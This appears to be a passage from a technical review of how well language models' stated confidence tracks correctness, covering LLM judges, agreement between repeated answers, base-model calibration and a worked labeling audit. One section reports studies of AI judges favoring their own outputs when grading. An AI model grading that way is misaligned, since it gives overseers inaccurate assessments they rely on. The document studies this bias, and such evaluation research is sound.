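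Their measure is designed to catch such cases by checking each subject category separately. A category such as algebra counts if the model's accuracy there is at least γ and its mean confidence is within τ of that accuracy. The score is the number of categories that count, averaged over many pairs of γ and τ with γ > τ + 0.5, so a category can count only if its accuracy and mean confidence are both above 50%.

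Qwen's score is 11 times JiuZhang's, but both are close to the bottom of the scale, so neither model's confidence would be safe to rely on. The maximum score is the number of categories, eight or ten depending on the dataset. By the paper's formula, a single category with 75% accuracy and a 5-point gap would add about 0.24, more than Qwen's entire score.

The paper's comparison also makes standard measures look worse than they are. It calculates ECE by grouping answers by subject instead of by confidence. Ordinary ECE would be about 0.18 for JiuZhang and would also understate the problem, but a reliability diagram would show the 40-point gap. The paper gives JiuZhang a Brier score of 0.049, which a model that is right about half the time could reach only if its confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. The figure is probably an average squared gap per category. An ordinary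 Brier score, calculated answer by answer from the table above, would have revealed the problem. It is about 0.32, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by stating 50% every time.

Checking categories is still worthwhile, but it takes many labels. Two of the datasets had only 24 questions per category. If a model gets 14 of 24 right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 39% to 76%, so luck partly determines which categories count. Errors can also cancel out or be diluted within a category, as they can within a confidence bin.

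### How good the judges' labels were

The three judges were unanimous in 53% to 75% of cases, depending on the data. If their errors were independent, each judge would have been right about 81% to 91% of the time and the majority about 90% to 98%. Label errors unrelated to confidence shrink the difference in mean confidence and AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor. If the majority is right 90% of the time and about half of the choices are correct, that factor is 0.8, so the true difference would be 0.006 instead of the measured 0.005. Random mistakes therefore can't explain the result, though a shared bias could.

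In the first of two checks, Woo and colleagues flipped 10% or 30% of the labels at random. JiuZhang's score stayed at about 0.02, while the score for s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model, fell from 0.142 to 0.103 and then 0.059. This shows that extra random errors don't make a poor score look good. It doesn't show what would happen with better labels, or with errors that follow a pattern.

The second check, which kept only the unanimous cases, is more informative:

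| Model | Score, all labels | Score, unanimous labels | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.209 | 0.597 | 0.388 |
| s1.1-7B | 0.142 | 0.996 | 0.854 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.123 | 0.588 | 0.465 |
| JiuZhang3.0-7B | 0.019 | 0.047 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.000 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

JiuZhang stays far behind Qwen, so the reversal still holds. But s1.1-7B moves ahead of Qwen, and the three best scores roughly triple or more, so the measure depends heavily on which labels are used. Unanimous cases are probably also easier, because one solution is more clearly better. The difference in mean confidence rose only slightly, to 0.008, and 38% of the choices made with at least 90% confidence were still wrong.

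A more serious limit is that many pairs may not have contained one right and one wrong solution. Six of the 11 smallest models solved more than 90% of the 360 new mathematics problems. If both of their solutions were about that accurate, both were right in at least 80% of pairs. The prompt's criteria for the better solution were "correctness, clarity, and mathematical insight", so when both were right, a "wrong" choice means only that the model and the judges differed on style. JiuZhang got only 14% of the misconception questions right, so it was mostly choosing between two wrong answers. The study is good evidence that stated confidence doesn't predict agreement with the judges, but weaker evidence that it doesn't predict correctness.

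The models were also small. Eleven had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the other two were Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. The strongest current models might do better.

### Whether a model knows more about itself than others do

One argument for self-assessment is that a model might have information about its own answers that no other model has. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When the models were given both the questions and the answers, Qwen was better at predicting both models' correctness, probably because it had learned more of the material. When they were given only the questions, Llama predicted its own correctness with 69.35% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 69.0% accuracy.

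The test had little chance of detecting special self-knowledge, so this result is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Llama got about 66% of the questions right, so predicting "right" every time would have scored about 66%.

Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the past answers of eight models, each labeled right or wrong by a judge that had the answer key. Its predictions were much better than the models' own confidence:

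| Source of confidence on MMLU | Llama3.1-8B, ECE | Llama3.1-8B, AUROC | Gemma3-27B, ECE | Gemma3-27B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own P(True) | 0.219 | 0.807 | 0.197 | 0.707 |
| The model's own stated percentage | 0.160 | 0.805 | 0.160 | 0.738 |
| Predictor trained on that model's answers | 0.017 | 0.857 | 0.037 | 0.811 |
| Predictor trained on eight models' answers | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.029 | 0.865 |

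The first two rows had no such training, so the table mostly shows the value of labels, about 10,000 for each model. But the last row has a higher AUROC than the one above it, so other models' mistakes helped predict a given model's mistakes. The general predictor also worked on Qwen3-32B, a model it had not trained on, with an ECE of 0.029 compared with 0.073 for that model's own token probabilities. On a different dataset, it ranked answers well but needed some new labels to be well calibrated.

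Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that tests like this can hide self-knowledge. They trained probes to predict a model's correctness from its own activations or from another model's activations on the same question. Over the full test sets, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions. A probe on the second model could therefore pick up that model's knowledge of whether it was right, which would usually predict whether the first model was right too.

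Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, probes on the model's own activations were now better by about 5%, for every model and dataset. On mathematics there was still no advantage. They suggest that the factual advantage comes from each model's own memory of facts. The test exaggerates how useful this is, because on these questions any knowledge the second model has of its own success predicts the first model's failure. The result is still good evidence that some self-knowledge exists. When choosing a judge, an advantage this small would often matter less than how much the judge knows about the subject.

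### Overconfident judges and judges that favor themselves

A model that reviews its own work acts as a judge, and judges tend to be overconfident even about other models' work. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on 350 pairs of answers, each with one right answer and one subtly wrong one. GPT-4o chose correctly 49.7% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 39 points. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 64.3% of the time, with an ECE of 18 points. The two best judges, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1-0528, were right about 77% of the time, with ECEs of about 12 points. Some judges scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the study counted undecided or unusable verdicts as wrong. If so, some of the apparent overconfidence comes from the scoring method.

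Judges may also favor answers they wrote themselves. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) explains why the evidence for this is hard to interpret. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may simply be choosing correctly. A fair test has to separate such choices from cases where the judge prefers its own wrong answer to a better one.

A judge's recognition of its own outputs seems to contribute to self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* used an index on which values above 1 indicate self-preference. On a programming test, the index reached 1.88 for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own. Self-preference also grew with output length on that test and on a medical one, possibly because long outputs are harder to check. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM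 Judges* (2026) found that telling a judge who wrote an answer also biases its verdict.

Hiding who wrote an answer would not make self-assessed labels reliable, because a model can approve its own wrong answers out of ignorance as well as favoritism. For example, a model that learned the wrong capital of a country will probably approve that answer whoever wrote it. A tester can separate the two causes by having the model judge its own wrong answers and identical ones from other models. If it approves both equally often, ignorance is the likelier cause, and a judge with different knowledge may help. If it approves its own more often, hiding who wrote them may help too.

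### What repeated self-improvement does to confidence

Some developers have a model revise its answers using its own feedback, or train it on its own output. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two small models criticize and revise their own MMLU answers over several rounds. Expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rise, and high-confidence answers became less accurate. In their results, recalibrating once after the last round gave the lowest ECE, although the paper's abstract attributes the lowest ECE to recalibrating after every round.

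Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions and trained it on its own answers, repeating this for five rounds. They measured its confidence on 600 separate multiple-choice questions, after using labels to calibrate the starting model. Accuracy (57.3% to 56.7%) and AUROC (0.711 to 0.704) hardly changed, but average confidence ended 4.9 points above accuracy. Among the most confident fifth of the answers, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

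This drift isn't inevitable. Suppose a model gives answer y with probability p(y) and trains on samples drawn from exactly those probabilities. Each sample pushes the model toward making that answer more likely, in the direction ∇ log p(y). The average push is

Σ p(y) × ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Common answers push more often, but rare ones push harder, and the two balance out.

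The training procedure broke this balance by using each answer twice, which caused most of the drift in the model's token probabilities, and by leaving out the least likely tokens when sampling. When Sumit and colleagues corrected both in a single run, the spread of the token probabilities stayed almost constant over the rounds. Confidence on the multiple-choice questions still drifted, but downward, so a stable spread on one task doesn't guarantee calibration on another.

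Rescaling the model's probabilities each round, until their average spread matched that of the calibrated starting model, also corrected most of the drift without new labels. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on reference answers, this reduced ECE from 0.247 to 0.057, about as low as recalibrating with labels (0.059). The method needs labels once, at the start, and relies on accuracy staying roughly the same. If accuracy fell while the spread stayed constant, the new overconfidence would be undetectable from the model's probabilities.

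### Where self-assessment works

Self-assessment works much better as a confidence score than as a correctness label. Xie and colleagues collected "Yes" probabilities from five open models on arithmetic and trivia, and found AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.86 when they checked them against answer keys. Getting each probability required one extra token per answer and no special training. The probabilities were usually too extreme, which they attribute to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards good answers without requiring calibrated probabilities.

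Further training on labeled examples largely fixed this. Averaged over seven tasks, some of which used the probability of the answer itself as the confidence score, Qwen3-4B's AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879 and its ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034. After this training, the model was tested on trivia questions and looked up documents only when its confidence was low. It searched for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from searching every time.

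Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a reward for calibrated confidence to reinforcement learning. Their method improved calibration and kept accuracy high, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The method also requires labels, because the reward depends on whether each answer is right.

Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, come closest to improving calibration without labels. They trained four small models using each model's own P(True) as the target, since it was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. ECE fell by 56% to 78%. This can work partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. But the tester still needs correctness labels to check whether ECE has fallen.

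Models can also learn to predict how a judge will rate their answers. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Base could predict GPT-5.4's ratings of its answers well above chance before any special training. Brief training on 160 examples improved the predictions, and the improvement held up when other judges rated the answers. This could save the cost of running a judge, but the model learns to predict the judge's ratings, not whether its answers are correct. If the judge overrates confident nonsense, a model that predicts the ratings accurately will overrate it too.

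Self-assessment ranked answers well in Xie and colleagues' tests, but confidence was almost uninformative in Woo and colleagues'. Apart from the differences in labels, a likely reason is that a model can get a good AUROC over a mixed set of questions if its confidence only tracks how hard each question is, as a simulation in the first section showed. Such confidence doesn't help the model choose between two solutions to the same problem. A tester could check this by pairing a right and a wrong answer from the same model to the same question, and counting how often the right one gets the higher score.

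## Agreement between repeated answers as a substitute for labels

A tester can ask a model the same question again and see whether the answer changes, instead of asking the model to grade its own answer. Answers that a model has learned well tend to recur, while guesses tend to vary, so agreement is some evidence of correctness even if nobody checks the answer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses this agreement to calibrate confidence with only two answers per question and no correctness labels. The method makes confidence match how often the model repeats its answer, which can be far from how often the model is right.

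### Why two answers are enough

The method relies on self-consistency, the probability that a new answer agrees with the first. Estimating it accurately for one question takes many answers, and a reasoning model may write a thousand tokens or more for each. Zollo and colleagues avoid generating that many because calibration is measured over groups of answers, so only the group's average has to be accurate.

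Take all the answers with the same raw confidence score u, such as a token probability of 0.8. Ask each question once more and record B = 1 if the new answer agrees with the first and B = 0 if it doesn't. If an answer's self-consistency is S, then B equals 1 with probability S. Averaged over all the answers with that score,

E[B | u] = E[S | u]

so the share of matching pairs estimates the group's average self-consistency.

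Suppose 1,000 answers have the same raw score, and the model would repeat half of them 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, for an average of 70%. Asking each question one more time brings the total to 2,000 answers and estimates that average with a standard error of 1.4 points. The tester could instead collect 100 answers to each of 20 questions. That would give an accurate figure for each question, but the standard error of the average would rise to 4.6 points because 20 questions are a small sample.

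In one comparison by Zollo and colleagues, a method that sampled 800 answers, mostly in pairs, gave better calibration than one that sampled 8,000 to estimate self-consistency separately for each question. The method that used fewer answers also had a separate recalibration step, which accounts for some of its advantage.

### Isotonic regression

Raw scores rarely repeat exactly, so the tester has to pool answers with similar scores. Isotonic regression does this without bins chosen in advance. It finds the confidence values closest to the observed zeros and ones, by squared distance, under the constraint that confidence never falls as the raw score rises.

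The procedure puts the answers in order of raw score and starts with the observed values. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbors until nothing is out of order. Here is the result for eight answers:

| Position by raw score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second answer agreed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
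| Fitted confidence | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

A new answer gets the fitted confidence of the answer with the nearest raw score, so after fitting, the model has to answer each question only once.

With enough questions, the fitted confidence will be calibrated to self-consistency for any raw score, even a useless one. If every answer had the same raw score, for example, they would all get the overall agreement rate, which couldn't be used to rank them. The guarantee is also weak at realistic sample sizes. The bound on the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6), where n is the number of questions, so halving it takes at least 64 times as many questions.

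Zollo and colleagues also train a predictor on the model's activations to get a more informative raw score. They use half of the questions to train it to predict which answers the model will repeat, and they fit the isotonic regression on the other half.

### What repeated answers cannot measure

Consider all the answers given with confidence c. Let s be their average self-consistency and a their accuracy. The calibration gap splits into two parts:

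a − c = (s − c) + (a − s)

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so

|a − c| ≤ |s − c| + |a − s|

Averaging over all the answers gives the same bound for the whole calibration error. The gap between confidence and self-consistency is measurable on unlabeled data, and isotonic regression can shrink it. The gap between self-consistency and accuracy depends on a, which can't be measured without correctness labels.

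Suppose a model gives 90 answers that it would repeat 95% of the time, and 60 of them are right. Fitting confidence to agreement gives all 90 a confidence of 95%. This matches self-consistency exactly, but only 67% of the answers are right, so the model is overconfident by 28 points. More repeats would only confirm the 95% agreement, but 20 gold labels would probably expose the problem. If 13 of the 20 were right, the Wilson interval for accuracy would be 43% to 82%, which is entirely below 95%.

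Fitting to agreement can even make a calibrated model overconfident. If the model had originally stated 67% for these answers, its calibration error would have been zero, but the method would have raised its confidence to 95%.

Agreement can also be too low. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability q and various wrong answers with probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on. Two answers agree with probability q² + Σwᵢ², so

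agreement − accuracy = Σwᵢ² − q(1 − q)

If the model is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are all different, two answers agree only 36% of the time. If it is right 30% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, they agree 58% of the time. Agreement understates accuracy in the first case and overstates it in the second. Over a mixed set of questions these errors partly cancel, so average agreement can match accuracy by chance.

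### Results on 36 pairs of models and datasets

Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, on two mathematics datasets, and six of the nine also on three sets of factual questions. For each of the 36 pairs of model and dataset, they used 400 questions for fitting and 600 for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

| Confidence score | ECE, all | ECE, mathematics | ECE, factual | AUROC, all |
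|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.268 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.635 |
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, fitted to agreement | 0.069 | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.647 |
| Trained predictor, fitted to agreement | 0.083 | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.685 |
| Trained predictor, fitted to gold labels | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.732 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.836 |

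Fitting token probabilities to agreement cut their ECE by about two-thirds. On mathematics, the result was nearly as good as with gold labels. Little was left to improve there, since by the earlier small-sample formula even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of about 0.04. On factual questions, where the formula gives about 0.06, the methods without labels did clearly worse than the one with labels.

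AUROC barely changed, because isotonic regression keeps the order of the raw scores except where it creates ties. This step therefore doesn't help a tester pick out the doubtful answers.

Agreement among 100 answers had a higher ECE on factual questions than token probabilities fitted to agreement, even though it measures self-consistency almost directly. This is probably because a less informative score gives overconfident and underconfident answers the same confidence, so their errors cancel. Suppose the model repeats half of its answers 90% of the time and gets 75% of those right, and repeats the other half 30% of the time and gets 45% of those right. Using self-consistency as the confidence gives an ECE of 0.15. If a raw score doesn't distinguish the two groups, fitting it to agreement gives every answer a confidence of 60%, which is also the overall accuracy, so ECE is zero. The AUROCs,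 0.836 for agreement and 0.647 for the fitted token probabilities, are consistent with this explanation.

Agreement performed worst on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions. For the five Qwen3 models, agreement among 100 answers had a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.204 there, compared with 0.037 on the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K. Its Brier score on WebQuestions was 0.232, worse than the score of about 0.226 from assigning each model's overall accuracy to every answer. Some of this error may come from the labels, since the study graded factual answers by matching text. If a model gives the same correct paraphrase every time and the matching rule rejects it, the study records high agreement on a wrong answer.

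Zollo and colleagues also fitted confidence on one kind of question and tested it on another:

| What changed between fitting and testing | Token probability, raw | Token probability, fitted | Trained predictor, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the mathematics problems | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Mathematics dataset | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Factual dataset | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

When the mathematics dataset changed, fitted token probabilities had a higher ECE than raw ones because the relationship between token probability and agreement had changed. The models were not repeating many mistakes, since agreement among 100 answers remained well calibrated on these problems, with an ECE of 0.035. A tester can detect and correct this change in the relationship without labels by asking a few hundred of the new questions twice.

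### How often models repeat their mistakes

Larger commercial models repeat mistakes too. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked five of them each question 50 times. GPT-5.4, one of the five models tested, grouped answers with the same meaning. The researchers took the most common answer as the model's answer and that answer's share of the samples as its confidence. They call the resulting calibration error Sem-ECE, short for semantic-sampling ECE.

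Using the same samples to choose the most common answer and measure its share tends to overestimate that answer's probability. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one will make up 62% of ten samples on average, although its true probability is 50%. Wang and colleagues therefore also choose the answer from half of the samples and measure its share in the other half. With 50 samples, this correction lowered ECE by at most 0.02. Zollo and colleagues' method doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't use the second answer to choose the first.

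The table shows the corrected version on the factual questions of SimpleQA and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE):

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement | HLE accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.52 | 0.18 | 10.1% | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 20.5% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.38 | 0.17 | 15.1% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
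| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.61 | 0.35 | 6.9% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 5.3% | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence in 12 of 15 comparisons, including five on a third dataset. It was still badly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, where its ECE was at least 0.44 for every model. This is probably partly because the exam selected questions that earlier models had failed, and a mistake that a model makes every time is more likely to pass this filter than an occasional one. Wrong answer keys add to the problem because they turn a right answer that the model gives every time into a repeated mistake.

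Fitting confidence to agreement is risky without first checking how closely agreement matches accuracy. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's most common answer made up 83.5% of the samples on average but was right only 48.2% of the time. The model's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy, so fitting it to agreement would probably have made its calibration worse.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, counted how often models repeated their mistakes. They asked two models 100 trivia questions and drew three more answers to each. All three extra answers agreed with the mistaken answer in four of one model's nine mistakes and two of the other's eight. That is six of 17, with a Wilson interval of 17% to 59%, so the true share is very uncertain. Agreement also ranked answers less well than stated confidence did, with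 AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790 against 0.956 and 0.937. However, with only three extra answers, agreement can take four values, which produces many ties.

Asking a different model for the second answer would catch some of these mistakes. But many would remain, because different models often make the same mistake, as Kim and colleagues found.

### Borrowing confidence from the base model

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a base model's confidence as the substitute for labels. A base model, which has not been trained as an assistant, is often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Later training (post-training) usually makes the model more accurate but also overconfident. The method therefore uses temperature scaling to bring the post-trained model's option probabilities close to the base model's on unlabeled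 questions.

The method uses only the questions on which both models choose the same option. To see why, suppose the base model gives option A 60% and option B 15%, while the post-trained model chooses B with 95% confidence. The base model prefers A, and the post-trained model is more likely to be right, so matching its confidence to the base model's 15% would make it underconfident. With four options, temperature scaling can't lower the confidence in the chosen option below 25%, so such questions can push the temperature up without limit.

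On MMLU, the method reduced the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct across 57 subjects from 23.68% to 8.60%, while temperature scaling with gold labels reduced it to 9.75%. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each subject on a small validation set, so the labeled version had few labels to learn from, and the result doesn't show that the base model's confidence is better than labels in general. For Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, the labeled version did better, with an ECE of 8.59% against 9.47%. With ten bins and only about 250 test questions per subject, even a perfectly calibrated model could average an ECE of about 7%, and all four calibrated results are close to that level.

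The base model doesn't have to be an earlier version of the model under test. Luo and colleagues used three small base models to calibrate GPT-4o on medical questions, and its ECE fell from 21.2% to between 7.0% and 8.0%, depending on the base model. The best-calibrated base model reduced ECE the most.

The bound for self-consistency also applies here, with s as the base model's confidence. We can measure how far the two models' confidence differs using unlabeled questions, but we need labels to check whether the base model is calibrated on these questions.

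Zollo and colleagues found that the base model's probability for the final answer was not calibrated in their tests. Its average root-mean-square error was 0.41 to 0.66 for the five Qwen3 models, compared with 0.08 to 0.14 for agreement among 100 answers. Including the reasoning lowered the error to between 0.22 and 0.33, but AUROC was below 0.5 for every model, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones.

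The two studies used the base model differently. Luo and colleagues mostly had it choose among lettered options, then used its confidence in its choice to set one temperature. Zollo and colleagues had it assign a probability to each free-text answer from a reasoning model and used that probability as the confidence in the answer, whether or not the base model would have given the same one. A base model that hasn't worked through a problem may assign a low probability to the correct number. On GSM8K, the Qwen3 models got about 91% of the problems right, but the base models' answer probabilities had an error of 0.81. With accuracy that high, nearly all of the error must have been underconfidence.

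These results show that a base model's probability for another model's answer is a poor confidence score. Nobody applied the temperature method to the reasoning models, so the results don't show that it fails on them. Luo and colleagues extended the method to free-text answers by asking both models whether an answer was correct and keeping the cases where they gave the same verdict. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, this reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 31.0% to 5.2%. Repeating that test on reasoning models would give a fairer comparison with agreement between repeated answers.

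### Confidence trained with labels can fall back on consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found that a confidence predictor trained on labels from one subject and used on others may still end up tracking consistency. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. On separate test topics, the correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the percentages stated by models without this training.

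Confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant ones it followed how concentrated the model's probabilities were, whichever option they favored. Yax and colleagues measure this concentration, or consistency, from the entropy of the probabilities, on a scale from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when one option has all the probability. Consistency differs from the chance of repeating an answer, but both are high when a model always makes the same mistake. For example, a model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

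Qwen3.5-9B showed both patterns. When Yax and colleagues trained it on arithmetic and tested it on similar arithmetic, its confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When they trained it on some medical topics and tested it on others, its confidence correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. It was far too confident on many medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Across the ten models, training on arithmetic produced confidence that tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine.

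So labels from one subject may not help a model recognize its repeated mistakes in another. The evidence covers only small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, and results might differ for larger models or longer answers.

### Checking the methods still takes labels

All of these studies, including those whose methods need no labels for fitting, used gold labels to check whether the confidence scores were calibrated. A tester with no answer key can measure how often a model repeats its answers on new questions, but has to assume that repetition relates to accuracy as it did on the published datasets. That relationship differed greatly between datasets, even when the models were the same.

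When labels are scarce, it is worth using some of them to check the answers that the model repeats most consistently. Mistakes that vary between attempts already show up as disagreement, but only a label can reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

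## A worked audit with 10,000 answers and 200 human labels

This constructed example combines these methods. An assistant gives 10,000 answers and states a confidence of about 95% for 6,000 of them, 80% for 3,000 and 50% for 1,000. A tester randomly picks 2% of the answers in each group, and people label them.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Labeled | Right | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
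| 95% | 6,000 | 120 | 102 | 85% | 78% to 90% |
| 80% | 3,000 | 60 | 42 | 70% | 57% to 80% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 30% to 70% |

ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.09. A perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.03 with the same numbers of labels. The model is therefore probably miscalibrated, but the ECE doesn't show where.

### Three possible verdicts

Before labeling, the tester chooses a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Each bin then gets one of three verdicts:

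- Miscalibration shown: the interval excludes the stated confidence.
- Calibration within the tolerance shown: the whole interval lies within 5 points of the stated confidence.
- Evidence insufficient: neither of these is true.

With very large samples, the first two can both be true, and the model is then miscalibrated by an amount too small to matter. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) avoids this overlap in a similar problem, deciding whether an update has changed a model's accuracy. Its three verdicts are that accuracy rose by more than the tolerance, fell by more than the tolerance, or stayed within it.

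In the 95% bin, the interval for accuracy ends at 90.3%, so the tester has shown miscalibration. The bin would not quite meet the stricter rule, which requires overconfidence of at least 5 points, because the labels establish only 4.7. Checking three bins raises the risk of a false alarm to as much as 14%. Correcting for this with 98.3% intervals doesn't change the result, because the 95% bin's interval is then 76% to 91%. The result would also hold if seven of the 18 answers marked wrong were actually correct, but not if eight were.

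The 80% bin has the same observed gap of 10 points but half as many labels. Its interval extends to 80.1%, just past the stated confidence, so there is not enough evidence that the model is overconfident in this bin. If the true accuracy is 70%, the tester would need about 137 labels in the bin to have an 80% chance of detecting the overconfidence.

In the 50% bin, accuracy matches confidence exactly, but 20 labels are too few to show that the model is well calibrated there, since they are also consistent with an accuracy of 30% or 70%. Showing calibration to within 5 points would take about 1,050 labels, more than the 1,000 answers in the bin. About 510 would be enough if the claim covered only those answers, because labeling half of them removes much of the uncertainty. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between the error rate in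 a fixed set of records and the error rate of the process that produced them.

### Whether the error changes a decision

A 10-point gap may or may not matter to someone using the answers. Suppose checking an answer costs $1, and a user checks only when the expected loss from not checking exceeds $1. At a stated confidence of 95%, the user expects 5% of answers to be wrong. Based on the labels, the true error rate is between 9.7% and 22.5%.

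If a mistake costs $4, the expected loss without checking is at most $0.90, so the user is right to skip the check despite the miscalibration. If a mistake costs $15, the stated confidence implies a loss of $0.75 per answer, but the real loss is at least $1.46, so the user should check. If a mistake costs $10, the loss is between $0.97 and $2.25, so the labels leave it unclear whether to check, even though they show miscalibration.

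*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure for decisions like this, called cutoff calibration error. For each range of confidence scores, it sums outcome minus confidence, so positive and negative differences cancel, and divides by the total number of answers, including those outside the range. The error is the largest absolute result over all possible ranges. In the example, the top bin contributes −0.06 and the middle bin −0.03, so the range from 80% to 95% gives 0.09. If the middle bin had been underconfident by 10 points instead, ECE would still be 0.09, but cutoff calibration error would be 0.06.

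If losses run from 0 to 1, the extra loss from acting whenever confidence exceeds a given cutoff, instead of the best possible cutoff, is at most twice the cutoff calibration error. Rossellini and colleagues also bound the sampling error for any distribution of scores, but their bound is very cautious. With 200 labels it is about 1.6, which is too large to be useful because the calibration error can't exceed 1, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 200,000 labels. With only three confidence values, the tester can get a much tighter estimate of the sampling error by calculating it directly, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 for the measured 0.09.

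ECE gives a stronger guarantee, because it also covers users who adjust the confidence scores in arbitrary ways before acting. But Rossellini and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably estimate it from a sample when the scores vary continuously. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains a closely related problem. If every answer has a different score, the user could in hindsight have replaced each score with the outcome, so even a perfectly calibrated model seems to have caused avoidable losses, however large the sample. The paper avoids this by having users round the scores before acting. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the adjustments that count. A sample is enough if the adjustments must keep the scores in order, but not if they can be any smooth function.

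The assistant in the example states only three confidence values, so none of these difficulties arises. For a model with continuous scores, the simplest solution is probably to choose a bin beforehand and compare its accuracy interval with the user's break-even point.

### Adding a judge

The tester now runs a judge on all 6,000 answers in the top bin. On the 120 labeled ones, it accepts 98 of the 102 right answers and 9 of the 18 wrong ones. It matches the human labels 89% of the time, and its sensitivity is 96%, with an interval of 90% to 98%. But its specificity is only 50%, with an interval of 29% to 71% because there are only 18 wrong answers.

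It is hard to measure how well a judge catches mistakes when the model makes few of them. If the assistant had been as accurate as it claimed, 120 labels would have turned up only about six wrong answers, and a judge that caught three of them could have had a specificity anywhere from 19% to 81%. Narrowing that interval to 10 points either way takes about 92 wrong answers, which means labeling about 615 answers when 85% are right and about 1,840 when 95% are.

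Suppose the judge accepts 5,340 of the 6,000 answers, or 89%. The standard correction gives an accuracy of (0.89 − 0.50) / (0.96 − 0.50), or about 85%. The corrected accuracy would be 72% if the specificity were really 29%, and 89% if it were 71%.

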